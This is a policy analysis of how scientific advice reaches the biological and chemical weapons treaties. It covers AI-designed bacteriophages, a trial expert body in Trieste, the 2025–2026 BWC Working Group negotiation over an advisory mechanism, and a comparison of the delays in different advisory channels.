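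Even after this experiment, designing a dangerous human virus is still a long way off. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to generative design of bacteriophages with genome language models*, Simon Jackson, who leads a phage research group in New Zealand, pointed out that only about 5% of the designs worked and that half of the working phages had picked up mutations, so evolution had probably helped. Patrick Cai of the University of Manchester said the next challenge was to scale the method up to much larger and more complex genomes. Bacteria have far larger genomes than ΦX174, so the Trieste group's doubts about microbes are now better supported than its doubts about viruses.

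The developers of Evo 2 also excluded viruses that infect people, animals and plants from its training data. Thomas Inglesby and Moritz Hanke of Johns Hopkins University welcomed this precaution in a commentary in *Science*. In *AI just created a virus not found in nature*, Kovac quotes their warning that users could partly undo it by training the models further on data from pathogens. Nobody knows how easy that would be or how well it would work. According to CIDRAP's *AI-created bacteriophage overcame resistant bacterial strains, but experts emphasize need for safeguards*, Inglesby and Hanke thought nobody should use such data to generate pathogens that infect people, animals or plants.

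On 17 August 2026, the chair of the BWC Working Group, Brazilian ambassador Frederico Meyer, opened its session by mentioning recent reports of AI-designed viruses not previously seen in nature. CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026) quotes his warning that "a gap may emerge" between such capabilities and states' ability to understand and govern them. He spoke eleven days after the article appeared in *Science*, but eleven months after the preprint. Without an advisory body, Meyer could raise the subject but could not give delegates an agreed assessment of what the experiment meant.

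### The other judgements

Protein design was a good choice of priority. The National Academies committee agreed in 2025 that existing tools could design and redesign toxins, though it expected any harm to be local rather than epidemic in scale. The best evidence for the choice was a weakness that Microsoft researchers had found in DNA screening. They were still keeping it confidential when the Trieste group met, so an advisory body that relied on published science would have missed it.

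The gap between a design and a physical product also remains important. The Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and Biosecurity Issues* (2026), a briefing for American lawmakers, noted in November that someone still has to make and test an AI-generated sequence to find out whether it does anything. The phage researchers had to do the same with their designs. Laboratories that run experiments with little human help could narrow this gap. The Trieste group recognised this when it discussed robotic systems, and it expected such systems to need engineers and programmers to maintain them.

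Gavi's *AI‑designed viruses are a test of whether biosecurity can keep pace* points out that each step from a design to an organism is a chance to stop misuse. On 5 November 2026, the White House announced that anyone receiving federal money for life-science research must buy synthetic DNA from certified suppliers, who check the customer and the sequence. The policy places duties on suppliers and their customers, but not necessarily on developers of design software.

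One of the group's more general judgements was that AI models could not develop research questions and hypotheses through reasoning, though the participants said this limit might ease with time. By 2026 models could do this, and researchers were connecting them to automated laboratories to plan and run experiments.

They also expected the themes of their small-group discussions to stay relevant for at least five years, until early 2029. So far they have been right. Disinformation, unequal access to AI and the use of AI to check compliance all still matter. SIPRI reports that in 2025 the United States invited other countries to join an initiative on AI and verification. But themes this broad were unlikely to become irrelevant, so the forecast did little to help states decide what to study first.

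### What a trial without governments could test

The trial showed that scientists from 32 countries could produce a clear, balanced account of a difficult subject in two days. An Iranian and several Americans held official roles, at a time when their governments agreed on little in Geneva. The trial also showed that such a body needs a lot of support. IAP found the experts through its member academies and other contacts, and its staff obtained visas for those who needed them.

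The organisers called the exercise "compelling evidence" that a two-tier body would be feasible and beneficial, and wrote that the structure was more than a political compromise. But they did not test a single-tier body for comparison, and they were assessing their own work. Before the Trieste meeting, they had announced in the InterAcademy Partnership's *IAP Convening Global Biosecurity Experts in Trieste* that the meetings would help establish an advisory board.

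No state had anything to lose in Trieste, because no one's export licences or research budget depended on the wording of the report. The organisers also chose the topic and the experts. In a real body, governments might argue for months over whether to begin with AI, vaccines or access to equipment. States would nominate candidates, and some members might stay close to their delegations, as Katie Smallwood found at the OPCW, even if they sat under their own names.

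The participants therefore had little practice in handling a serious dispute. At UNIDIR's event in August 2026, speakers discussing the OPCW's board said that recording dissent in a final report can be more useful than removing it. The Trieste group recorded its disagreement about whether AI would help poorer countries catch up. Recording dissent would be much harder if the group disagreed about whether a technique used in one member's national laboratories could help to make a weapon.

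## The negotiation over a permanent BWC scientific advisory mechanism

Revill and colleagues' 2021 study for UNIDIR on the BWC's options for scientific advice covers the small scientific boards of the OPCW, the International Criminal Court and the UN Secretary-General. BWC states have since drafted a science and technology advisory mechanism that combines such a board with the open meetings already familiar to them, but as of 7 December 2026 they had not agreed to create it.

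The negotiation goes back to the 2022 Review Conference. According to the BWC Working Group's *Draft final report of the Working Group* (2025), the conference decided in paragraph 19 of its decisions "to develop with a view to establishing" a mechanism to review new science and advise states. Paragraph 18 uses the same words for a mechanism on international cooperation, though some later accounts swap the two numbers. The wording committed states to work on both mechanisms but not to create either.

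The conference gave this job to a Working Group open to all states parties. It allotted the group 15 days a year from 2023 to 2026, required it to adopt its report by consensus, and urged it to finish before the end of 2025 if possible. The group also had to cover verification, national laws, help for countries under attack and several other subjects. Delegates first had one collected text to negotiate in August 2025, more than two years after they started.

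### How the mechanism would work

The chair's draft of October 2025, with the changes that delegates provisionally accepted in 2026, describes a mechanism with three parts.

| Part | Who would belong | Formal meetings | Main task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Review Group | One expert from each state party that nominates one | Four days a year | A general review of the chosen topics |
| Reporting Committee | Up to 25 experts | Two meetings a year, three days each | Findings and recommendations on the same topics |
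| Temporary working groups | Up to 15 specialists each, including outsiders | As needed | A report on one narrow subject |

Suppose the states wanted advice on AI-designed viruses. The Review Conference would choose a broad theme, such as AI in biology, and states or the experts could propose a narrower topic within it. The chair of the mechanism would write to every state party, and each would have 60 days to nominate an expert. These experts would meet in Geneva and write a general review. The Reporting Committee would then study the topic in more depth, meeting in Geneva and informally online. If the committee needed people who build AI models, a temporary working group could bring them in.

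Under the October draft, members would serve three-year terms as individuals, not as government representatives. They could make recommendations but could not decide policy.

A temporary working group would normally get 60 days' notice before its first meeting. Its members could agree to meet sooner, because delegates recognised that some questions could not wait. An earlier proposal had provided for emergency meetings, but CBW Events points out that this would have started an argument over what counts as an emergency.

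All states parties would pay for most of the mechanism through their regular contributions to the treaty. In February 2026 they provisionally agreed that these contributions would cover the participation of Reporting Committee members, and that temporary groups could also use voluntary donations. Under the October draft, however, regular contributions would pay for the Review Group's meeting but not for experts to attend it. A government that could not afford to send its expert to Geneva would need a sponsor to take part in the Review Group, which is meant to include every state party. Donors have provided such sponsorship for the Working Group, paying for 33 experts from developing countries to attend in August 2026.

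The Implementation Support Unit would organise the meetings. Under the October draft it would grow from four posts to seven, but the draft is unclear about what the three new people would do. The annex on science assigns them only to the science mechanism, while another annex also assigns them to the cooperation mechanism and other new duties. In February delegates provisionally agreed on the paragraph about staff but left the numbers blank.

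The mechanism would be awkward to start under a plan that gained support in February. The mechanism's chair would consult states and draw up a list of committee members, which the Review Conference would accept or reject as a whole. The chair would therefore have to be in office before the conference, but the mechanism would not exist until the conference created it. Many delegations also want to choose the committee from the Review Group, which would have to exist even earlier. CBW Events therefore saw a strong case for a special arrangement the first time. Frederico Meyer, the chair of the Working Group, warned in August that unless the 2027 Review Conference could put the decisions into effect immediately, some of them might have to wait until the next conference in 2032.

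### Experts who disagree

Some delegations wanted all the experts who worked on a report from the mechanism to agree on it. Many of these delegations also accepted that a report could record which experts held which views. The October draft tries to provide both by having each body adopt its reports by consensus, "including different and any minority views".

Under that rule, members would only have to agree that the report described their disagreements about the science fairly. A toxicologist who thought a technique was harmless could have her view printed beside the majority's. But a member who wanted to keep a finding out could still refuse to accept the report, and the draft doesn't say what would happen then. Letting the chair publish the report with the objection attached would be safer.

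Governments also disagree about whether to require consensus among themselves. Under one version of the draft, the Review Conference would choose its broad themes "by consensus". Some delegates wanted to keep those words, while others wanted to delete them because they thought the Working Group should not tell a Review Conference how to operate.

Delegates also disagreed about how the mechanism would be renewed. In February they differed on whether it should continue until a Review Conference ended it, or stop unless each conference renewed it. By August they had provisionally accepted renewal by each conference, according to the United Nations' *4th Meeting, 9th Session of the Working Group*, an automatic transcript. They left open whether the text should specify that renewal needs consensus. If the text requires consensus, any state could end the mechanism after five years by withholding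 its agreement. The biodiversity treaty's horizon scan lapsed in a similar way.

### Reports every year or every five years

On 18 August 2026 the delegates discussed when the experts should report, and to whom. Under the draft, the committee would write yearly reports "for consideration by the Review Conference", which meets about every five years. Britain objected that holding five annual reports until then "seriously undermines the value of that scientific advice". The United States, supported by France and Germany, proposed sending a report to the Meeting of States Parties each year. Panama pointed out that nobody would wait five years to approve cooperation projects, and Singapore also wanted yearly reporting.

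Russia based its objection on Article XII of the treaty, which makes the Review Conference responsible for taking account of new science. The Russian delegate said that because the article had not changed, states should still consider such reports at the Review Conference. Cuba also refused to send them to the Meeting of States Parties. Russia is right that the treaty assigns the formal review to the Review Conference, but Article XII does not prevent governments from reading a report earlier, and BWC states, including Russia, discussed science at yearly meetings for most of the 2010s.

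Iran was more concerned with how the committee's advice would reach governments. It wanted the committee to report to the Review Group, which would consider the report and send its own advice to the Review Conference. Every country could have an expert in the Review Group, so this arrangement would keep a small committee from advising governments directly. Iran's position fits its long-standing worry that others will use new science as a reason to restrict trade. Germany noted that if the committee met after the Review Group but before the conference, the Review Group might never see the report.

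A small group led by Pakistan found a compromise the next day. The Review Group would report to states every year, and the Review Conference would receive a compilation of the five years' work. Iran kept the reporting route it wanted, the British and Americans got yearly reports, and negotiators did not have to specify in the text what the Meeting of States Parties could do with them.

That question remains open for the whole package. Some governments want the yearly meeting to take decisions that keep the mechanism running, and others would leave all such powers to the Review Conference. Under the second approach, if a Review Conference could not agree on the 25 committee members, the committee might have none for five years. States avoided a similar gap after the 2016 conference by letting the 2017 meeting adopt the work programme. The mechanism would be fragile if nobody could repair it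 between Review Conferences, although there is a case for caution about giving the yearly meeting these powers, since many states parties were missing from the list for the 2025 meeting.

### Who could start a temporary group

The dispute over the yearly meeting also affects temporary working groups. If only a Review Conference could create them, a question that arose in 2028 would have to wait until about 2032. Some states would therefore let the Meeting of States Parties create them too.

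The drafts also include a written silence procedure. The chair of the mechanism would propose a group by letter, and the group would be created unless a state objected. This is much faster than waiting for a meeting, and a government that wanted to stop the group would have to object openly. But a single objection would be enough to block it, whereas the OPCW's director-general can create such a group without a vote. Delegates asked who would approve the money for a group created this way.

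On 20 August they provisionally accepted the paragraph on creating these groups, after adding that each would exist "for a specific time". Meyer had already set aside the question of the yearly meeting's powers as too divisive for the full session.

Events during the same week show how much work such groups might have. UNODA lists a 45-minute morning briefing on what current AI systems can do in biology, with speakers from OpenAI, Anthropic and the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory. Panama, Peru and the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security organised a lunchtime event on mirror biology. Its programme included a suggestion that a future science mechanism might track the subject. The mirror life warning thus reached a BWC meeting twenty months after publication, but only at an optional event.

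### Conflicts of interest

The October 2025 draft required members with conflicts of interest to disclose them, and allowed the chair of the mechanism to ask those members to step aside from a subject. The chair and vice-chairs could also dismiss a member who broke the code of conduct. By August 2026 delegates were debating a weaker paragraph, under which members of the committee and of temporary groups should submit a statement to the Implementation Support Unit. A German delegate recalled that the negotiators had deleted earlier text on the consequences of failing to disclose.

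Russia opposed the entire paragraph. Its delegate argued that national practices differ, that the government nominating an expert is responsible for the choice, and that unfounded accusations could be used to block experts from working. Cuba said nobody could verify the statements. Meyer, who chaired the discussion, repeatedly asked whether the states would punish the scientist or the government if an expert lied.

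Canada, Australia, France, Germany and others replied that disclosure is routine in science and not a punishment. The United States said that an expert with no conflicts might also have less useful experience. A vaccine company's chief scientist could be the best person to explain how factories work, as long as readers knew who employed her. Poland said the OPCW's board has similar rules and that it had never seen a government abuse them. India mentioned concerns that such rules could become politicised and suggested making disclosure voluntary. Panama thought this could undermine the mechanism.

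Russia's fear of false accusations should be addressed, and the British suggestion that a chair review the membership of anyone who gives an inaccurate statement would at least provide a procedure. But the OPCW's experience shows that nomination by a government can't guarantee an expert's independence from it. Forman and colleagues wrote in 2025 that the BWC mechanism must act as an independent body to build trust, and a disclosure statement is a modest requirement for that purpose.

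France suggested that experts submit their statements before appointment, and Peru wanted them to update the statements throughout their term. The delegates did not settle the paragraph that day.

### Balance and observers

The Reporting Committee would have 25 seats for 188 states parties, so at least 163 countries would have no expert on it at any time. Most delegations that spoke therefore wanted the text to include a commitment to a fair geographical spread. Niger proposed "reflecting equitable geographical representation". It chose "reflecting" because under the earlier wording, "with due reflection of", states would only have to try to achieve this. Algeria, Thailand, South Africa and Panama were among those that supported the proposal.

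Delegations found it harder to agree on gender. Cuba, Spain, South Africa and several others wanted the term "gender balance", which they regarded as standard UN language. Russia and Iran preferred a reference to equal opportunities for men and women, and China could accept either. The United States wanted no reference to geography or gender and was the only delegation that declined to join a consensus. Its delegate gave no reason in that exchange. One argument for its position is that a committee this small needs the best available specialists, and every further condition narrows the choice.

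The best specialists on a subject don't all work in the same few countries. On the last day of the August session, a Ugandan delegate pointed to his country's frequent outbreaks and said he would be shocked if experts discussed such problems without anyone from the places affected, according to a United Nations transcript. A scientist who has investigated Ebola in Uganda knows things about recognising an unusual outbreak that a protein designer in California does not. The same day, Spain rejected a compromise on gender because it considered "gender balance" already a concession.

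The mechanism's meetings would be closed, which should make it easier for experts to speak freely. A country without an expert in the Review Group could send an observer to it, and anyone else would need the chair's written approval to attend. One draft rule would require all observers to be citizens of states parties. Australia pointed out in February that some observers would come from bodies such as the World Health Organization, whose staff may have any nationality. Israel, for example, is outside the treaty (BWC Meeting of States Parties, 2025), so the rule would exclude an Israeli epidemiologist sent by the WHO. Delegates did not resolve this in February. They also disagreed about whether to name the organisations the experts should work with.

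### The link to international cooperation

Many developing countries believe richer ones have neglected Article X, the promise to share biology for peaceful purposes, and they insisted on a mechanism for cooperation alongside the one for science. The October draft provides for an Advisory Group of all states parties, a Steering Group of 20 countries and a voluntary fund. A health ministry could, for example, ask for money to train laboratory staff to identify an unfamiliar virus.

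Some of the links between the two mechanisms are practical. The Steering Group would consult the scientists about discoveries that could lead to new projects, and countries with better laboratories would have more experts to nominate. But the stronger link is political, because some governments want both mechanisms to have equal prominence. In August, delegates therefore reordered paragraphs so that the decisions on the two would mirror each other.

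Export controls are the hardest part of the cooperation text. Some importing countries want to be able to challenge a refusal to sell them equipment. Exporting countries insist on deciding for themselves whether a sale might help someone make a weapon. India and Norway led talks on a compromise, under which states could discuss opportunities and obstacles in the Advisory Group. Australia preferred "challenges" to "obstacles", which Cuba, Belarus and Iran wanted to keep. The United States welcomed the progress but was not ready to accept the text. It proposed adding a sentence on the importance of national controls in preventing the spread of biological weapons. China then wanted the sentence before the American one to refer specifically to Article X.

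Delegates argued over whether the Advisory Group "may", "should" or "will" write a factual report on cooperation. The United States preferred "may", which would make the report optional, and Iran wanted "will".

States also disagreed about who could pay into the fund. The United States objected to contributions from anyone other than states parties, although every other delegation that spoke on this in the full session on 18 August wanted a wider pool of donors. The Netherlands warned that it was unlikely to contribute by itself if the European Union could not. CBW Events found the American concerns unclear and thought they might reflect a change of policy. India recalled that the talks had begun with a fund paid for by all states and had moved to a voluntary one in search of consensus, which meant that developing countries had already given up a guaranteed source of money.

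Disputes over export controls can hold up the science mechanism. An Indian diplomat explained that delegations cannot appear to give way on one subject before they know what they will get on the others, according to a United Nations transcript (2026). The Working Group must adopt its whole report by consensus, so a government that agrees with every line about scientific advice can still block the report over export controls. Exporting countries could also lose the science mechanism if they refuse any discussion of their licences.

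Separating the science body from laboratory assistance would not necessarily help. Many governments that want the assistance would have little reason to accept a body that might produce new arguments for controls. Linking the two gives each side something it wants and may be the only way to establish either mechanism.

### Who is holding up the talks

Before the August session, CBW Events identified Iran and Russia as the two delegations that had objected in recent sessions, while the vast majority broadly supported the draft. Ministers from the two countries had met a week earlier and promised to cooperate more closely in several forums, including the BWC.

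Russia also used its agreement on one subject as leverage on another. On 18 August it refused to confirm several passages about the science mechanism until others confirmed paragraph 16 of a separate annex. In the February draft, paragraph 16 dealt with verification. One of the passages Russia held up would have created a list of ten reserve candidates for the Reporting Committee. The Russian delegate said his country was only asking others to stand by text they had accepted informally. That was a fair request, but it meant that a dispute over another subject delayed the choice of scientists.

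Russia could also be flexible. It proposed a sentence that put all formal meetings in Geneva, and the others accepted it. When South Korea defended online meetings for the committee, Russia offered a shorter text that allowed them.

The list of objectors changed with almost every paragraph of the text, and the United States was not consistently on either side. It argued for yearly reports and disclosure of conflicts of interest, and it helped to organise an event on using AI to carry out the treaty. But in August it withheld agreement on geographical and gender balance, outside donors and the text on transfers. Iran supported fair geographical representation and, according to the Indian diplomat leading the small-group talks on export controls, took part in them constructively.

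### How much of the text is agreed

In the drafts, green marks text that delegates have accepted in a formal session, and yellow marks text they have accepted only in informal talks. CBW Events (2025) reported that about half of the draft was green at the close of the December 2025 session. States then moved a week of talks from the August session to February.

| Date | Share of the draft | What the figure includes |
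|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | About 50% | Green |
| Start of the February 2026 session | About 60% | Green and yellow |
| End of the February 2026 session | About 75% | Green and yellow |
| End of the August 2026 session | 93.5% | Green and yellow |

The numbers measure how much text delegates have accepted, regardless of its importance, so a long description of training courses counts for more than the words "by consensus". Meyer said in February that the remaining parts might be the most difficult, and in August he compared the task to climbing the Himalayas, where the last steps are the problem.

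Even the green text is provisional. Delegates have accepted it *ad referendum*, which here means that it holds only if they later agree on the whole document. Meyer reminded them that "nothing is agreed until everything is agreed" and said he had no doubt that delegations would reopen green text in December.

The August session had already shown how easily delegates can reopen yellow text, which they have accepted only informally. When Meyer asked them to confirm it, someone objected to the first paragraph. In February, Russia had described the discussion as only a "first reading" of the draft, a description Meyer firmly rejected.

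### Diplomats who come and go

The negotiation has lasted longer than many diplomatic postings, so the people involved have changed. Meyer took over as chair in August 2024 after his predecessor moved to a new job. A new French vice-chair arrived a year later, and Meyer's main assistant left in February 2026. Leonardo Bencini, the Italian ambassador who had presided over the 2022 Review Conference, told the group on his last working day in Geneva in August that he could not see many faces from 2022.

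People who weren't at a negotiation have to rediscover why its text says what it does. During the discussion of online meetings, a South Korean delegate compared the process to a memory test, because the group had debated the paragraph months before and then "forgot why it's here". Delegates also had to work out whether a 2011 decision asking for information "biannually" meant twice a year or every two years. Those who had attended the conference knew it meant every two years. The others could check the versions in the five other official languages, which were clear.

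The loss matters more for scientific advice than for a reporting deadline. In February, CBW Events reported that many delegates who spoke about the independence of experts had no direct experience of how scientific advice works, yet were writing detailed rules for it. By August the discussion was mostly about legal wording, and Richard Guthrie, who writes the reports, suggested reminding delegates of the ideas behind the wording before they met again.

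To speed up the August talks, Meyer divided the open issues among groups that met at the same time. This was a further problem for small delegations, some of which had only one person available. Australia could not accept one compromise at first because its delegates had been in other rooms and had not seen the text. They agreed to it later that day.

### The last session

In his farewell speech, Bencini was optimistic about a deal in December but warned that without one "the whole process risks imploding". He said states would then go back to where they had been in 2021, because they would not repeat the work they had done since. Guthrie found it hard to see what the 2027 Review Conference could achieve after a failure, since many governments would not want to spend another four years on talks that might produce no agreement.

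He reported that a few individual delegates were already wondering about another forum. An obvious choice would be the 1925 Geneva Protocol, which bans the use of biological weapons. Scientific advice could support investigations of alleged attacks under that treaty. The protocol also has no equivalent of Article X, so states would not have to balance two mechanisms. But many developing countries would probably see this as a way to get the science body without the cooperation they were promised.

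The tenth and last planned session opened on 7 December 2026 with five working days left. UNODA placed it in the Tempus Building, a temporary structure at the UN's Geneva headquarters. Guthrie had found small-group talks more effective in August, when delegates met in a hall with several small rooms one floor below.

In a video message for the opening, UN Secretary-General António Guterres said the treaty lacks a permanent body to assess new science, a mechanism for cooperation and a way to verify compliance, according to The Brussels Times' *UN chief warns against spread of AI-enhanced biological weapons* (2026). Hürriyet Daily News' *AI boosting biological weapons threat* quotes his warning that technology "is outpacing the institutional capacity to govern it". Guterres urged the states to agree on their report that week and to give the new mechanisms enough people and money.

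Guterres could add urgency, but he had no vote and could not settle the disputes over consensus, the yearly meeting or export controls. On the day he spoke, the states had not yet agreed on a report. Their session was due to end on 11 December. They would then hold their yearly Meeting of States Parties from 14 to 16 December and set the dates of the 2027 Review Conference. Even if the Working Group adopted the report, that conference would have to approve the mechanism.

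## How long each channel takes and where the delay arises

The table below gives the dates for seven attempts to advise states about a technology, and for the negotiation over a BWC advisory mechanism. The figures in brackets are months since the date in the second column. For example, August 2014 to December 2022 is 100 months.

| Case | First raised | Experts assessed it | Assessment reached treaty delegates | Joint decision |
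|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knockout chemicals (CWC) | October 2002 | October 2012 (120) | October 2012 (120) | December 2021 (229) |
| Genome editing (BWC) | August 2014 | August 2018 (48) | August 2018 (48) | None by December 2022 (100) |
| AI in chemistry (CWC) | April 2018 | March 2026 (94) | March 2026 (94) | None yet |
| AI-designed toxic molecules | September 2021 | June 2022 (9) | March 2026 (54) | None yet |
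| Mirror life | February 2022 | December 2024 (34) | August 2026 (54) | None yet |
| Biodiversity horizon scan (CBD) | July 2023 | February 2024 (7) | February 2024 (7) | November 2024 (16): scan not renewed |
| Trial advisory body (BWC) | November 2023 | February 2024 (3) | December 2024 (13) | None sought |
| BWC advisory mechanism | December 2022 | Does not exist yet | Does not exist yet | 2027 at the earliest (48 to 60) |

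Choosing a starting date takes some judgement. The row on AI in chemistry starts with the OPCW board's April 2018 report, which had a section on AI. The OPCW traces its interest to October 2012, when the board remarked on the growth of chemical databases, and starting there would add 66 months. The mirror life row starts with the dinner at which Kevin Esvelt described the danger to David Relman, although two other scientists had published a warning thirty years earlier. The last row starts with the states' decision to develop a mechanism. The forecasting study has no row because it was not an attempt to warn a treaty body.

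### Noticing, assessing and agreeing

Scientists were slow to notice a danger when it fell between their specialities or when nobody had asked them to look. Hardly anyone followed up the 1992 letter on mirror organisms. The drug-discovery company found its toxic molecules in less than six hours, but it looked only after a conference had invited it to think about misuse. The median forecast of when AI would outperform teams of virologists was more than five years too late. A faster treaty procedure would not have helped in any of these cases, because nobody yet had a finding to submit. States could shorten this delay only by paying people to look for such dangers.

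Assessment takes less time than the table suggests. Of the 94 months listed for AI in chemistry, 80 passed before the working group's mandate began. The board recommended the group 73 months after its 2018 report, and setting it up took another seven. The mandate lasted 12 months, and the group's report appeared two months later.

Preparation that the board had requested took up some of the seven months. In the OPCW's *Report of the Scientific Advisory Board at Its Thirty-Eighth Session* (2024), the board asked for carefully drafted terms of reference, ideally after a scoping workshop, so that the group could answer specific questions. The board also listed two other subjects that might need their own groups, including chemicals that act on the central nervous system. The OPCW can run only a limited number of groups at once, so some subjects have to wait.

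The biodiversity experts and the scientists in Trieste worked faster, but their reports were less thorough. The biodiversity experts left twelve of their seventeen priorities unassessed, and the Trieste scientists had two days to cover all of AI and biosecurity.

Once an assessment exists, how quickly it reaches states depends on whether someone has a duty to pass it on. The OPCW's director-general presented the AI report to the Executive Council a week after it was issued, and the biodiversity secretariat sent out its experts' results within eleven days. The Trieste report took more than nine months to reach a side event in Geneva, and the mirror life warning took twenty months. A single government can move much faster. The UK government, for example, held its round table on mirror life within about a month.

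In the BWC, states spend most of the time trying to agree. Of the 100 months in the genome editing row, 52 came after the expert meeting of August 2018, and states reached no joint conclusion in that time. The CWC states took 109 months after their board's report to decide on knockout chemicals, even though they could vote.

The negotiation over the BWC mechanism has had little meeting time for its length. CBW Events (2026) counted 50 working days on substance before the August session, with ten left, which makes 60 days over four years. More days would probably have helped with the drafting, but they would not have settled which states may refuse to export equipment to which others.

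A quick decision after an assessment does not guarantee a useful result. The biodiversity parties took the least time between the two, nine months, and decided to drop the scan. Advice can also stall when it needs no joint decision. According to the OPCW, its board repeated the first recommendation of its working group on biotoxins, which concerned casualties, in April 2025. The group had worked in 2021 and 2022 and made the recommendation at the end of its mandate.

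### Who asks, who answers and who pays

The channels also differ in who controls the advice, and these differences explain some of the delays.

| Channel | Who sets the agenda | Who the experts are | What happens to disagreement | Resources |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BWC expert meetings, to 2020 | States, by consensus | Delegates and invited guests | Chair lists views; reports need consensus | Three staff |
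| OPCW board and its groups | Mainly the director-general | Individuals; governments nominate board members | AI group worked by consensus | Staff, laboratories, donations |
| CBD expert group | Parties set the task; experts choose priorities | Specialists from several disciplines | Reviewers' comments published separately | Secretariat; about a week for assessment |
| UN panel on AI | The panel, within its mandate | 40 individuals appointed by the General Assembly | No member has to endorse every point | UN staff, donations |
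| UN Secretary-General's board | Members, on the Secretary-General's advice | Unpaid scientists and UN officials | Discussions are confidential | Small secretariat |
| Proposed BWC mechanism | Review Conference sets themes | Individuals nominated by states | Reports would include minority views | Up to three extra staff in the draft |

The quickest arrangement is to let one official put questions to the experts, as the OPCW does, though the agenda then depends on that official's interests. States have a fair claim to set the agenda together, since they pay for the advice and bear the consequences, but agreeing on the first topic can take them months.

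If experts must all accept every sentence of a report, they will either negotiate for a long time or remove the points they disagree on. They can finish sooner if the report can record differing views, and delegates then learn what remains uncertain.

None of these arrangements guarantees independence, though disclosure rules help. The AI panel and the Secretary-General's board require members to declare conflicts of interest, but BWC delegates were still arguing over such a requirement in August 2026.

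### Two UN bodies without a treaty

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has worked faster than the OPCW's group on the same subject. According to the United Nations' *FAQ*, the General Assembly created the panel by consensus on 26 August 2025. More than 2,600 people from over 140 countries applied, and the Assembly appointed 40 of them in February 2026. The members first met on 3 March and published a preliminary report on 1 July. Forming the panel therefore took about six months, and producing the report took about four. No country may have more than two members, and the UN does not review or approve the findings.

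The United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026) records that panel members held one three-day meeting in person and more than 60 meetings online. The report represents a "broad consensus", and no member has to endorse every point. Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund gave money or other help, and staff from several UN bodies helped draft it.

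States created this panel less than a year after committing to it in the Global Digital Compact of September 2024. They also acted by consensus, so the consensus rule alone cannot explain why the BWC talks have taken so long. The panel was easier to accept because it cannot set rules or prescribe policy, and its mandate excludes military uses of AI. It also faced no dispute like the one over export controls in the BWC.

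That exclusion limits what the panel can offer BWC states. The panel can study whether a terrorist could use AI to make a pathogen, but it considers the malicious use of biology and chemistry outside its mandate where the military domain is involved. This would presumably rule out studying a government's secret weapons programme, the original reason for the BWC.

The panel wrote that AI is progressively lowering the expertise non-state groups need to develop and deploy engineered biological agents, and that the extent of the risk and the conditions under which it could lead to a deliberate pandemic "remain poorly understood". This is a fair summary of the mixed results from tests with novices, but it gives a delegate little help in deciding what to do about DNA orders or laboratory controls. The panel plans shorter briefs on particular subjects. Its first list of possible topics includes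 child safety and financial markets but does not include biology, though the panel could still add it.

The panel presents its work to the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a forum for all UN members that first met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. The United Nations said more than 30 panel members were due to attend, giving governments an unusually good chance to question them within a week of the report's publication. At the report's launch, Secretary-General António Guterres told governments "do not wait" (UN News, 2026). But the dialogue has no power to regulate or enforce, and its next session is planned for 2027.

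The Secretary-General's Scientific Advisory Board advises Guterres and his senior managers, according to its terms of reference (United Nations, 2025), although it is sometimes described as an adviser to UN members. It includes outside scientists, the chief scientists of five UN bodies and a network of research institutions. It has to meet in person only once a year, but smaller groups can meet on particular questions. The United Nations' *Scientific Advisory Board* (2025) lists science briefs for the Secretary-General and a horizon-scanning briefing for senior managers among the board's work that year.

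The board publishes the briefs, so states can read them. The United Nations' *Publications* page lists eleven between January 2025 and March 2026, on subjects from deep-sea mining to quantum computing. One on synthetic biology appeared on 14 January 2025. One on mirror life appeared on 9 March 2026, about fifteen months after the scientists' warning in *Science* and a month after the questions and answers from the WHO (2026), which had help from its advisory group on the responsible use of the life sciences.

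According to UN University's summary of the mirror life brief, the UN Scientific Advisory Board considered the risks of individual mirror molecules low and those of a self-replicating mirror organism extraordinarily high. The Board also warned that progress on the components could make such an organism cheaper to build and so enable more people to try.

Both bodies can reach a wide audience without waiting for a treaty meeting. But no treaty meeting has to put their findings on its agenda, and neither body has inspectors or laboratories. If the AI panel found that a new model could help someone make a toxin, it could tell every government within weeks, but it could not ask the OPCW's laboratories to develop a test for the toxin or require countries to report how they responded.

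### Whether speed matters

One argument for patience is that the BWC and CWC already ban weapons by purpose, so a new agent is illegal as a weapon even before advisers know about it.

Hasty warnings can also do harm. Early participants in the Spiez conferences overestimated how much 3D printing would help weapons makers, and a US threat assessment listed gene editing among weapons of mass destruction, though later assessments dropped it. A false alarm can lead to export controls that slow vaccine research in poorer countries, and delegates who have heard several may ignore the next warning. At the workshop reported by the University of Kent, 80 per cent wanted governments to consider regulating mirror life already, but 36 per cent said they did not know how risky creating it would be. Gérard Escher of the Geneva Science and Diplomacy Anticipator (GESDA) said in GESDA's *Science Diplomacy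 Week 2026 Day 1* (2026) that public accounts of mirror biology went beyond what the science had shown. He preferred a few clear, narrow red lines to a broad framework.

Telling everyone quickly can be dangerous in itself, which is why the Microsoft researchers kept the weakness in DNA screening confidential at first.

These are good reasons to be careful about what a warning contains and who receives it first. They are weaker reasons for a slow advisory system, because a ban still has to be backed by practical measures, and those depend on early notice. The screening companies needed months to test and install their repairs. Laboratories have to develop and check a method for detecting a toxin before an attack, since investigators may have only one small sample. Health ministries need time to buy equipment and train staff.

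The AI panel calls the problem an evidence dilemma because governments need evidence to act but may be too late by the time they have it. Its report cites a study in which the length of certain software tasks that leading AI systems could complete doubled every four to seven months. At that rate, the length would double 2 to 3.5 times in the 14 months between the start of the OPCW group's mandate and its report, making the tasks roughly four to eleven times as long. The study measured programming rather than chemistry, but it shows why a group should say when its conclusions will need review.

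How much speed matters therefore depends on the technology and on what states are asked to do. Twenty months is tolerable for mirror bacteria, which are probably at least a decade away, if governments use the remaining time, but it is too long for a flaw in software that people already use. States could also respond in stages. An early, uncertain warning is enough to justify testing a detection method or asking companies to check their software, but a new export control should wait for stronger evidence because mistakes would harm innocent people.

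### What each remedy would shorten

A standing group would mainly reduce setup time. The OPCW needed seven months to start its AI group, and the UN took about six to assemble its panel. The Global Solutions Initiative has proposed a permanent expert group for the BWC, modelled on the OPCW's board. This could shorten the wait by years, because a question that arose just after one BWC Review Conference might otherwise wait until the next. A standing group could also return to old subjects and correct its mistakes. But its members would not know every field, so it would still need specialists for new topics.

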